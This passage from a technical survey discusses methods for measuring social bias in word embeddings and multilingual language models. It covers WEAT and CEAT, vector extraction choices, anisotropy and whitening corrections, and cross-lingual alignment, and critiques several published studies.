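| Instruments, weapons | 1.53* | −0.03 | −0.23* |
| Male, female names and career, family | 1.44* | −0.58 | 0.64* |
| Mathematics, arts and gender terms | 1.00* | −0.17 | 0.26* |
| Science, arts and gender terms | −0.22 | −0.76 | 0.37* |
| Science, arts and gendered names | 0.23 | −1.13 | −0.59* |

Only the first row has significant results with the same sign in all three columns. On science and gender terms, a SEAT score of −0.76 is not significant, but a CEAT score half that size is. This reflects the different significance tests more than the strength of the evidence.

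### What a comparable corpus would need

Guo and Caliskan call their method "language agnostic", provided that suitable word lists exist. The sentences are at least as hard to get right as the word lists. Sadhu and colleagues needed about 3 million sentences for some 250 words, and had to account for Bengali suffixes to find them. Searching only for a word's bare form misses many sentences, while adding the wrong suffix can turn it into a different word. They used 21 groups of suffixes, each with 2 to 15 members, and assigned every test word to one group.

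Ambiguous words like "fly" need checking too, because the share of sentences with the wrong meaning will differ between languages. Rare words are a problem because the same few sentences recur in thousands of draws. For names, sentences about one local politician or footballer could determine the result.

The type of text should also match. Husse and Spitz point out that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American. The Bengali sentences come from sources such as newspapers, articles and books, so a difference between English and Bengali scores could reflect the difference between chat and journalism. Bengali's formal and informal varieties complicate the comparison further, and Hosain and Morol say in *Intrinsic Linguistic Bias in Formal vs. Informal Bengali Pragmatics* that earlier research on bias had not adequately addressed them.

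Husse and Spitz recommend testing on text that the model did not see in training. The Bengali study doesn't do this for BanglaBERT, because it uses the corpus that BanglaBERT's developers built to train the model. Translations of the same sentences, like the film subtitles that McCurdy and Serbetçi used, would keep the topics constant across languages, but they would bring back the problem of American names and situations appearing in every language.

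## Extracting a word's vector and correcting the space

CEAT draws one random sentence per word and repeats the test thousands of times. A simpler approach reduces each word to a single vector and runs the original WEAT once. The researcher then has to choose how to derive that vector from the many a contextual model produces for the word, and this choice can reverse a result.

### From many vectors to one

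Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared the main options for extracting a word's vector. The first choice is how to combine the pieces of a split word (a Stanford course handout gives the example of "kitten" split into "kit" and "ten"). Bommasani and colleagues tried using only the last piece, averaging the pieces, and taking the highest or lowest value in each dimension. The second choice is whether to feed the model the word alone or to collect sentences that contain it and combine the resulting vectors. The third is which layer to use.

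A method did well if its cosines ranked 4,917 word pairs, drawn from four collections, in the same order as human similarity ratings. Averaging worked best both for combining the pieces of a word and for combining a word's vectors from different sentences. Vectors taken from isolated words did much worse, probably because words almost never appeared on their own in the model's training data.

The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings for the 12-layer BERT. The number in brackets is the best layer, counting the fixed starting vectors as layer 0.

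| Vectors | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BERT, about 5 sentences per word | 0.52 (1) | 0.68 (1) | 0.46 (1) | 0.30 (1) |
| BERT, about 50 | 0.70 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.35 (3) |
| BERT, about 500 | 0.72 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.51 (3) | 0.39 (4) |

The best layers are all in the first third of the model, and performance drops sharply after that. The best layer moves later as the number of sentences grows. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to later layers varying more from one context to the next, which averaging reduces. For RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the starting vectors were best on all four collections. Yet most association tests on contextual models, including CEAT for three of its four models, use the top layer.

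*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that averaging needs a large corpus and one run of the model per sentence. Averaging also loses most of the differences between a word's vectors in different sentences. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single vector explained on average no more than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. An averaged vector can still match human ratings well, because people also rate words without a sentence. But a WEAT score from averaged vectors describes the word in general and may be a poor guide to how the model treats "Latisha" in a particular job application.

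Ethayarajh's method takes the first principal component of a word's vectors, the direction along which they extend furthest, instead of their average. The resulting vectors from ELMo and BERT often beat GloVe and fastText on standard benchmarks. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, so the method needs extra care in WEAT. If the software returns the opposite direction for "tulip", the word's association score changes sign.

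### Ten methods, one Tagalog test

For WEATHub, Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten ways of obtaining a vector. Eight combine four choices of layer with two ways of handling split words. The other two are fastText and the vector of the marker that BERT-type models place at the start of a text. They mention no surrounding sentences, so they presumably fed the words in alone. Here are the effect sizes for Test 7 (mathematics and arts) in Tagalog:

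| Layer | Average of the pieces | First piece only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Next-to-last layer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Average of all hidden layers | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Last layer | −0.65 | −0.12 |

The marker gave 0.84 (p = 0.03), the only significant result, and fastText gave 0.80. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves consider the marker a poor choice for WEAT. Someone who reported only the last layer would conclude that mathematics leans female in Tagalog, the opposite of the conclusion they would draw from fastText.

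The choice also affected statistically significant results. One of the new tests compares insults and words for disability, with female and male terms as attributes. In Chinese, it gave a significant reversed effect with the first piece of each word, but no significant effect with the average of the pieces. In Arabic, most methods gave a significant positive effect, but the starting vectors and the marker did not. On the older tests, Chinese and Japanese scores were consistently positive with vectors from BERT's hidden layers, but mixed or negative with fastText or the starting vectors.

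The result also depends on how researchers combine layers. WEATHub averages the vectors of all hidden layers and then runs one test, so a layer with long vectors counts for more. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* averages the layers' effect sizes instead, so every layer counts equally and an effect of 1 in one layer cancels an effect of −1 in another.

### Does more variance mean a better method?

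To choose among the ten, Mukherjee and colleagues introduced a heuristic that they call sensitivity:

$$\rho_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}V_{ijk}$$

*V* is the variance of the cosine distances (one minus the cosine) between all pairs of words in a list, averaged over the four lists of each test and then over the six tests. They reasoned that WEAT uses cosines, so a method whose cosines vary more will be more sensitive to changes in the word lists. The starting vectors had the highest *V*, closely followed by fastText. Among the truly contextual methods, the average of all hidden layers with averaged pieces had the highest *V*, and they used it for their main results.

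A very low score is a fair warning sign, since a method that gives every word the same vector would score zero. Beyond that, the heuristic has little to do with validity. Suppose a list has four insects, all at a distance of 0.4 from one another, so the variance of the distances is zero. A bad translation then replaces one insect with a word that lies 0.9 from the other three. Three distances are now 0.4 and three are 0.9, which raises the variance to 0.0625 and makes the method look more sensitive because of the translation error.

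The heuristic also compares words only within each list. A method could spread both the flower words and the insect words widely without placing the flowers any closer to pleasant words. Bommasani and colleagues' check against human ratings is much better evidence, although such ratings don't exist for all of WEATHub's languages.

Another problem with the heuristic is that it depends on scale. If all differences between cosines shrink to a tenth of their size, sensitivity falls to a hundredth of its value, but *d* doesn't change. This matters for newer models, whose cosines often fall within a very narrow range.

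### Vectors that crowd together

In many contextual models, the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so any two words look similar, a property called anisotropy. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured it as the average cosine between 2,000 random vectors. The average was 0.059 in word2vec, 0.192 in GloVe, 0.821 in BERT, 0.954 in RoBERTa and 0.997 in GPT-2.

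Some bias measures fail when vectors are crowded together. Bommasani and colleagues compared several measures on the same vectors, though WEAT was not among them. On gender, a measure that averages the size of the cosines gave 0.743 for the small GPT-2 and 0.216 for word2vec, which made GPT-2 look far more biased. A measure that subtracts one cosine from another gave 0.006 for GPT-2 and 0.068 for word2vec, which made GPT-2 look far less biased. Crowding explains both results, since it makes all cosines large and all differences between them small.

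WEAT is much less vulnerable than either. Suppose a two-dimensional space has "rose" and "love" at (1, 1) and "wasp" and "vomit" at (1, −1). The cosine of "rose" is 1 with "love" and 0 with "vomit", so its association score is 1, and the score of "wasp" is −1. Adding 9 to every first coordinate moves the words to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raises the cosine between "rose" and "vomit" to 0.98. The association scores shrink to 0.02 and −0.02, but *d* is 2 both before and after the change.

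This holds generally. Suppose crowding turns every cosine *c* into *α* + *βc*, with *β* above zero. Each association score is a difference between two averages, so *α* drops out and the score is multiplied by *β*. Then

$$d'=\frac{\beta\,(\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s_x-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s_y)}{\beta\,\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s_w}=d$$

The factor *β* also multiplies the test statistic of every regrouping, so the regroupings stay in the same order and the p-value doesn't change. An average cosine of 0.997 therefore doesn't prove that a WEAT score is wrong. Only a distortion that affects some words more than others can change the result.

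In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such distortions in these models, where a few "rogue" dimensions with very high variance dominate the cosines. Suppose a space has two dimensions. The first is rogue and reflects something irrelevant, such as word frequency, with a standard deviation of 10 over the whole vocabulary. The second reflects pleasantness and has a standard deviation of 1.

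| Word type | Original vector | After dividing by the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | (−3, 1) | (−0.3, 1) |
| Insect | (3, −1) | (0.3, −1) |
| Pleasant | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| Unpleasant | (−3, −1) | (−0.3, −1) |

In the original space, the flower word has a cosine of −0.8 with the pleasant word and 0.8 with the unpleasant one, because the flower word and the unpleasant word are about equally rare. The value of *d* is −2. After the division, the cosines are 0.83 and −0.83, and *d* is 2.

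### ML-EAT

One way to spot such trouble is to look at the cosines that go into *d*. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, designed a test that reports a result at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT. Level 2 takes each target group *T* alone and asks which attribute list it is closer to:

$$d(T)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}u_a-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}u_b}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{v\in A\cup B}u_v}$$

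where *u* is an attribute word's average cosine with all the words in *T*. The permutation test at this level reshuffles the attribute words. Level 3 gives the average cosine, with its standard deviation, for each of the four pairs of lists.

Here are five of the ten tests on the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used. An asterisk marks a significant effect. The last two columns give the average cosines of each target group with the first and second attribute lists.

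| Test | Level 1 | First group alone | Second group alone | Cosines, first group | Cosines, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| 3 (European, African American names) | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12 / 0.09 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| 6 (male, female names) | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.23 |
| 7 (mathematics, arts) | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
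| 10 (young, old people's names) | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.02 |

Only Tests 1 and 2 have the pattern people tend to infer from a high *d*, where one group of words is closer to pleasant words and the other to unpleasant words, as with flowers and insects. In Test 10, the names of both young and old people are closer to pleasant words, but the effect is weaker for old people's names. In Test 6, female names are strongly associated with family, while male names are only weakly associated with career. The *d* of 1.05 for mathematics and arts comes from differences of 0.01 between average cosines.

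Wolfe and colleagues sort results into nine patterns according to which Level 2 effects are significant. These labels can mislead when an effect falls just short of significance. Test 3 counts as "non-directional" because neither group alone has a significant effect, but with 50 attribute words the threshold is about 0.47, and the effect for European American names is 0.46. The cosines are more informative. African American names have cosines close to zero with both attribute lists, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to how rarely the names occur in the training text.

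Level 2 can also be more stable than *d*. In CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, adding "a picture that brings to mind" before each attribute word changed *d* for pictures of white and Black people from 1.05 to −1.20. Under Level 2, both groups were closer to unpleasant words with or without the phrase.

For the smallest GPT-2, Level 3 of ML-EAT gave average cosines between 0.97 and 0.99 for every pair of lists, and Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on that model's scores. For the largest GPT-2, the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.49. A high average is a useful warning sign, but Wolfe and colleagues give no cut-off. It doesn't invalidate *d* on its own, because compressing all the cosines by the same factor leaves *d* unchanged. ML-EAT also doesn't correct the spaces it flags.

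### Whitening

Ono and colleagues propose a repair called ZCA whitening (for zero-phase component analysis). It has four steps:

1. Collect a large sample of the model's vectors. For contextual models, Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For GloVe and word2vec, they sampled up to 100,000 words from the vocabulary.
2. Calculate the mean vector of the sample and subtract it from every test word's vector. This removes the shared direction.
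3. Find the axes along which the sample varies and the variance along each. Divide each vector's coordinate on every axis by the standard deviation there. A rogue direction shrinks and a quiet one grows.
4. Rotate the vectors back to the original coordinates and run WEAT as usual.

As a formula, a vector **x** becomes

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{U}(\boldsymbol{\Lambda}+\varepsilon\mathbf{I})^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{U}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

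where **μ** is the mean, the columns of **U** are the axes, and **Λ** holds the variances. The small number *ε*, here 0.001, prevents division by almost zero.

Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because, of all the transformations that equalise the variances, it changes the vectors least. The choice doesn't affect WEAT scores, because the other whitening methods differ from ZCA only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change cosines. Leaving out step 4 would therefore give exactly the same scores.

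They ran all ten tests on seven models before and after whitening. For the contextual models, they averaged each word's top-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences. Two of the models, here called SimCSE, are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. The fourth column is the average absolute change in *d* over the ten tests, calculated from the published scores. The last three columns are rank correlations with human ratings of similarity between words or, for STS-B, between sentences.

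| Model | Average cosine before | Tests with changed significance | Average change in *d* | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
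| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

Whitening reduced the average cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. This was almost guaranteed, because Ono and colleagues subtracted the mean of a sample and then measured the average cosine in the same kind of text.

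Of the 70 WEAT results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's score on Test 2 went from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues treat the first score as a missing association, but its one-sided p-value was 0.9993, so it was significant in the opposite direction, favoring weapons over musical instruments.

Racial effects shrank in 13 of 21 cases, including all three tests in GloVe, word2vec, BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2's effect on Test 4 fell from 0.94 to −0.33. But all six racial effects grew in RoBERTa and its SimCSE version.

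### Are the corrected scores better?

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) point out in *RPAM* that no one knows the true size of an association in a language model, so a new method has to be tested against human data. For models whose vectors are crowded together, whitening improves agreement with human word-similarity ratings. GPT-2's original top-layer cosines barely correlated with the SimLex-999 ratings (0.097), and whitening raised the correlation to 0.411. This makes GPT-2's raw WEAT scores hard to trust.

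Tests 1 and 2 also support whitening. Before whitening, 10 of the 14 results showed a significant preference for flowers or instruments, and 13 did afterwards. The exception is SimCSE RoBERTa, whose score on Test 2 dropped from 1.47 to 0.15. Ono and colleagues argue that when such a well-established preference is missing, distorted geometry is the likely reason, which would suggest that whitening distorted SimCSE RoBERTa's geometry.

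The case for whitening is weak for the less crowded models. The SimCSE models lost some accuracy on sentences and showed no clear gain on words. With word2vec, which hardly needed correcting, whitening reduced the effect on Test 7 from 0.97 to 0.09, while the score on WordSim-353 fell slightly and the score on SimLex-999 rose slightly. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise, so it can weaken a real association.

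RoBERTa seems to be an exception, because it is the second most crowded model but only one of its results changed significance. This is partly because counting changes in significance misses some large shifts. Four of RoBERTa's ten effect sizes moved by more than 0.5, three of them without crossing the 5% line. Still, its scores moved on average only about as much as those of word2vec, the least crowded model. This can happen because the average cosine mainly reflects the uniform squeeze, which cancels in *d*. A better predictor would be how unevenly the rogue directions affect the words in the test.

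No similarity benchmark here covers personal names, which five of the ten WEAT tests use. The data are also thinnest for names. Ono and colleagues searched at most 200,000 sentences for each word, and they don't report how many sentences they found for rare names. If a name's vector comes from one or two sentences instead of 20, it depends heavily on the person those sentences are about.

Wolfe and colleagues ran the same tests on the GPT-2 family with short template sentences, which allows another check. All four columns use the top layer.

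| Test | Small, template | Small, averaged sentences | Small, averaged and whitened | Largest, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.87 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.33 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 7 | −0.17 | −0.58 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 8 | −0.44 | −0.54 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
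| 9 | −1.20 | −0.01 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 10 | −0.44 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The first two columns cover the same model and words but differ by more than 1 on four of the ten tests. After whitening, the small model has the same sign as the largest one on eight tests. This agreement is encouraging because the two models learned from the same collection of web pages and the largest is far less crowded. The two exceptions are racial tests, on which the largest GPT-2 shows a significant bias that whitening removed from the small one. The shrinking racial effects are therefore the results least safe to treat as good news.

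### An earlier layer may do as well

Ono and colleagues used the top layer to match earlier association tests, although Bommasani and colleagues had already found that early layers fit human ratings best. The table compares the two studies, with WordSim-353 first and SimLex-999 second.

| Model | Top layer | Top layer, whitened | Best layer, not whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 / 0.097 | 0.620 / 0.411 | 0.640 / 0.455 |
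| RoBERTa | 0.446 / 0.266 | 0.559 / 0.457 | 0.692 / 0.510 |
| BERT | 0.560 / 0.412 | 0.658 / 0.465 | 0.702 / 0.501 |

The comparison favors the last column, because Bommasani and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each benchmark and used more sentences per word. Even so, choosing a different layer seems to help at least as much as whitening the top one. Hodel and colleagues report that an earlier embedding method, in its best settings, reached 0.66 for GPT-2 on WordSim-353, which is also above the whitened 0.620. Whitening an early layer might do even better, but Ono and colleagues didn't try it.

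They also didn't compare whitening with simpler corrections. Timkey and van Schijndel describe three. One subtracts the mean and divides each dimension by its standard deviation, as in the two-dimensional example. Another removes the few strongest directions. The third replaces each vector's values with their ranks, so that an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest. It needs no reference corpus, which would make it attractive for languages with little text.

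### What other languages would need

All the whitening results are for English. In a multilingual model, a researcher would have to decide which vectors define the mean. If each language's vectors cluster around a different centre, the mean over all languages matches none of these centres, and each language's words stay crowded together after the correction. Correcting each language separately avoids this, but then Turkish and German scores come from different transformations, and any difference between the Turkish and German reference texts affects the comparison. Translations of the same articles would be the safest reference texts.

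The amount of text also matters, because a model with 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate variances and covariances to estimate. In a small sample, the directions with the lowest variance are the least reliable, and whitening magnifies those directions.

The same correction can also affect two languages very differently within one model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) standardised Llama 2's vectors for English and Portuguese sentences containing noun compounds, and compared the ranking of the cosines before and after. In natural sentences, the two rankings correlated at 0.960 in both languages. In short neutral sentences, the correlation was 0.927 in Portuguese but only 0.650 in English. With template sentences, the correction alone could therefore create or hide a difference between languages.

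Each language would need its own check against human similarity ratings, or at least against Tests 1 and 2 with word lists by native speakers. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing the original scores next to the corrected ones. In a comparison between languages, readers could then see whether the correction changes the ranking.

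## Aligned spaces and multilingual models

Most of the comparisons so far used scores computed separately in each language's own space. Researchers can also put several languages into one space, by alignment or joint training, so that the cosine between a Turkish word and an English one is meaningful.

### Rotating one language onto another

The coordinates of a word embedding are arbitrary, so the cosine between vectors from two separately trained spaces is meaningless. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, compare such spaces to two maps of England drawn by cartographers without a compass. Both maps are accurate, but the major cities line up only after one map is rotated.

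A dictionary of word pairs shows how far to turn. If **x**ᵢ is the vector of a source word and **y**ᵢ that of its translation, all scaled to length 1, the method looks for the matrix **O** that makes the cosines between translations as large as possible in total:

$$\max_{\mathbf{O}}\sum_i \mathbf{y}_i\cdot(\mathbf{O}\mathbf{x}_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbf{O}^{\top}\mathbf{O}=\mathbf{I}$$

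The condition on the right makes **O** orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Smith and colleagues derive the condition from consistency. Two words should be equally similar whichever language the map starts from, so if a matrix maps English into Italian, its transpose must map Italian into English. A word mapped into the other language and back should also return to where it started, and only an orthogonal matrix guarantees both.

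With the dictionary's vectors as the rows of two matrices **X** and **Y**, one singular value decomposition, **Y**ᵀ**X** = **UΣV**ᵀ, gives the solution **O** = **UV**ᵀ. Using 5,000 English–Italian pairs, Smith and colleagues found that the Italian word nearest to a mapped English word was the right translation in 37% of test cases, or 43% with two refinements. The fit is therefore rough, especially for rare words. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to vectors from multilingual language models.

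Suppose a two-dimensional English space has "love" at (1, 0) and "rose" at (0.8, 0.6), and a Spanish space has *amor* at (0, 1) and *rosa* at (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating the English space by 90 degrees puts both English words on their translations. The cosine between "rose" and *amor* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the cosine between "rose" and "love" stays at 0.8.

An orthogonal map never changes cosines within a language, because

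$$(\mathbf{O}\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{O}\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{O}^{\top}\mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

and lengths stay the same too. *Linear Transformations for Cross-lingual Semantic Textual Similarity* (2018) credits Artetxe and colleagues with this argument for orthogonal maps. For WEAT, it means that a test with all four lists in Turkish has the same *d* and p-value before and after the alignment to English, even if the dictionary is full of mistakes.

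### Maps that also stretch

Several popular alignment methods do more than rotate the spaces. RCSLS, introduced in *Loss in Translation* (2018), relaxes the orthogonality condition. VecMap, as *IsoVec* (2022) describes it, centres and whitens both spaces before rotating them, then reweights and "dewhitens" them. Both methods can change the cosines between words in the same language.

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used both methods. In their German vectors, VecMap raised the test statistic for the translated Test 1 from 0.7 to 1.4, a change that rotation alone could not produce. The effect size stayed at 1.0 because the spread of the scores grew in proportion. With RCSLS, the Turkish effect size on Test 2 dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, although both numbers are very uncertain.

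This matters for the interpretation of Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They measured gender bias in 257 pairs of job titles such as Spanish *doctor* and *doctora*. For each pair, they took the average distance from the masculine form to male words like "he", and from the feminine form to female words like "she". The score is the average absolute gap between these two distances:

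$$\text{inBias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\operatorname{dis}(M_i,S_M)-\operatorname{dis}(F_i,S_F)\right|$$

where dis is one minus the cosine, averaged over the male words *S*<sub>M</sub> or the female words *S*<sub>F</sub>. All the words are in one language, yet the score changed with the language to which Zhao and colleagues aligned the vectors.

| Language | Not aligned | Aligned to English | To Spanish | To German | To French |
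|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that aligning vectors to a language with grammatical gender reduces bias and that aligning them to English increases it. However, only the vectors aligned to English showed an increase, and only those were downloaded ready-made. The researchers produced all the others themselves, with some changed settings.

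Their side experiment with Turkish makes grammatical gender an even less likely cause. Turkish has no grammatical gender, but aligning English to it lowered the English score to 0.059, a larger drop than with any of the gendered languages. The Turkish alignment was also the worst, with 53% of translations correct instead of about 80%. Unlike *d*, this measure isn't divided by a spread, so it falls whenever a map pushes all the cosines closer together. That effect may explain most of the drop.

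Alignment also changed the gender gap in a classifier's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier to predict people's occupations from short biographies with names and pronouns removed. With unaligned Spanish vectors, its accuracy for men and women differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points per occupation. The gap was 7.1 points with the vectors aligned to English and 4.3 with those aligned to French. Choosing an alignment by its effect on a task is reasonable, but these results don't show that aligning them to French made the Spanish vectors less sexist.

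### Targets in one language, attributes in another

An orthogonal map does matter when the lists come from different languages. Lauscher and Glavaš translated the 5,000 most frequent English words into the other six XWEAT languages and used the translations to align all 21 pairs of languages. They then tested each pair in both directions, for example with German words for instruments and weapons against Italian pleasant and unpleasant words, and the other way round.

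They report that the bilingual effects generally lie between the effects in the two languages, which makes them roughly predictable. The table shows four of the seven languages. Each number is an average over the six tests, and the diagonal shows the single-language averages.

| Target words | English attributes | German attributes | Croatian attributes | Turkish attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
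| English | 1.56 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| German | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| Croatian | 1.47 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Turkish | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Turkish targets with Croatian attributes score 0.29, but would score between 0.81 and 0.97 if the claim were right. Across all seven languages, fewer than half of the 42 combinations score between the two single-language averages.

The language of the attributes predicts the score much better. In this table, changing the attribute language while keeping the targets moves the score by 0.66 to 1.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.52 for changing the target language while keeping the attributes. English attributes give scores between 1.33 and 1.53 with targets from any of the other six languages. Croatian attributes give scores between 0.29 and 0.77 with English, German, Italian, Russian and Turkish targets, all lower than the score for Croatian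 attributes with Croatian targets.

The arithmetic of WEAT helps to explain this. If all vectors have length 1, a target word's association score is

$$s(w,A,B)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\mathbf{a}-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\mathbf{b}\right)$$

The part in brackets is a single direction used to score every target word. A badly translated target word therefore distorts only one score out of sixteen or fifty, while a badly translated attribute word changes the direction and affects them all. The same asymmetry appeared in the German version of Test 7, where the English gender words worked but the German ones didn't.

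The table also weakens the idea that Croatian scores low because its Wikipedia is small. The vectors for the Croatian target words come from that same Wikipedia, and they score 1.47 with English attributes. This doesn't prove that Croatian text contains the stereotypes. A good map puts *matematika* close to "mathematics", so a test with English attributes largely repeats the English test. A high bilingual score may therefore be weak evidence about the target language. There is good reason to check the attribute words when the score is low.

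### From static vectors to models of a hundred languages

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño compared more ways of combining languages. They started from fastText vectors trained on equal amounts of web text in nine languages. They aligned these to English with VecMap, once with a dictionary and once without. They also trained new vectors on mixed text, either English plus one other language or all nine together.

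Then they took word vectors from three multilingual language models: multilingual BERT (104 languages), XLM-R (100) and XGLM (30). For comparison, they also used single-language BERT models. They fed each word to these models on its own, without a surrounding sentence, and added up the vectors of the word's pieces.

The table averages their published effect sizes. The first two columns cover the translated lists in Arabic, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, the five languages other than English that have their own BERT model in the study. The last column uses the median of the native speakers' lists in German, Italian and Spanish, which each have at least ten sets.

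| Vectors | Test 1, translated | Test 2, translated | Test 1, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, one language | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Aligned to English, no dictionary | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Aligned to English, with dictionary | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| fastText, trained on two languages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| fastText, trained on nine languages | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Single-language BERT, starting vectors | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
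| Single-language BERT, next-to-last layer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Multilingual BERT, starting vectors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Multilingual BERT, next-to-last layer | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| XLM-R, starting vectors | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| XLM-R, next-to-last layer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| XGLM, starting vectors | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| XGLM, next-to-last layer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

They conclude that multilinguality weakens these preferences and sometimes reverses them. The weakening is clear in the language models. Training fastText on nine languages reduces the effect by roughly a quarter, a reduction they say is not statistically significant. The reversals are doubtful because every negative score on the translated lists has a 95% interval that includes zero. These scores look more like noise around zero than a preference for insects.

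The share of the drop that comes from multilinguality depends on the word lists. With the translated lists, the effect in single-language BERT is more than half as large as in fastText, and most of what remains disappears in multilingual BERT. With the native speakers' lists, most of the effect is already gone in single-language BERT, so there is little left for multilingual training to reduce. The comparison is loose because the BERT models also differ in training text and vocabulary.

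Lauscher and Glavaš mixed languages within a test, while España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño kept all four word lists in one language. They say that their bilingual results contradict Lauscher and Glavaš, because the effect in an aligned space was not halfway between the two languages. But a pure rotation would not have changed the scores of their single-language tests, so there was no reason to expect a halfway score.

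A model trained on text in several languages gives words with the same spelling a single vector, a problem that alignment avoids. The English list of pleasant words includes "gift", but German *Gift* means "poison", which is on the unpleasant list. In lower-cased text, the two words would share a vector.

### Do Thai speakers prefer insects?

Mukherjee and colleagues also used their WEATHub lists to compare multilingual and single-language models. In Thai, the multilingual DistilmBERT associated flowers with pleasant words, as expected, but a model trained only on Thai gave a significant effect in the opposite direction. The researchers found web pages saying that Thais regard some insects as delicacies. They also asked their Thai annotator, who said that eating insects is common but didn't connect it with liking or disliking them. They nevertheless favoured the Thai model.

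That is a weak basis for a cultural explanation. The annotator didn't support it, and the test compares insects with flowers. People who enjoy fried crickets may still find flowers more pleasant, and the English list that the annotators translated also includes maggots, bedbugs and mosquitoes.

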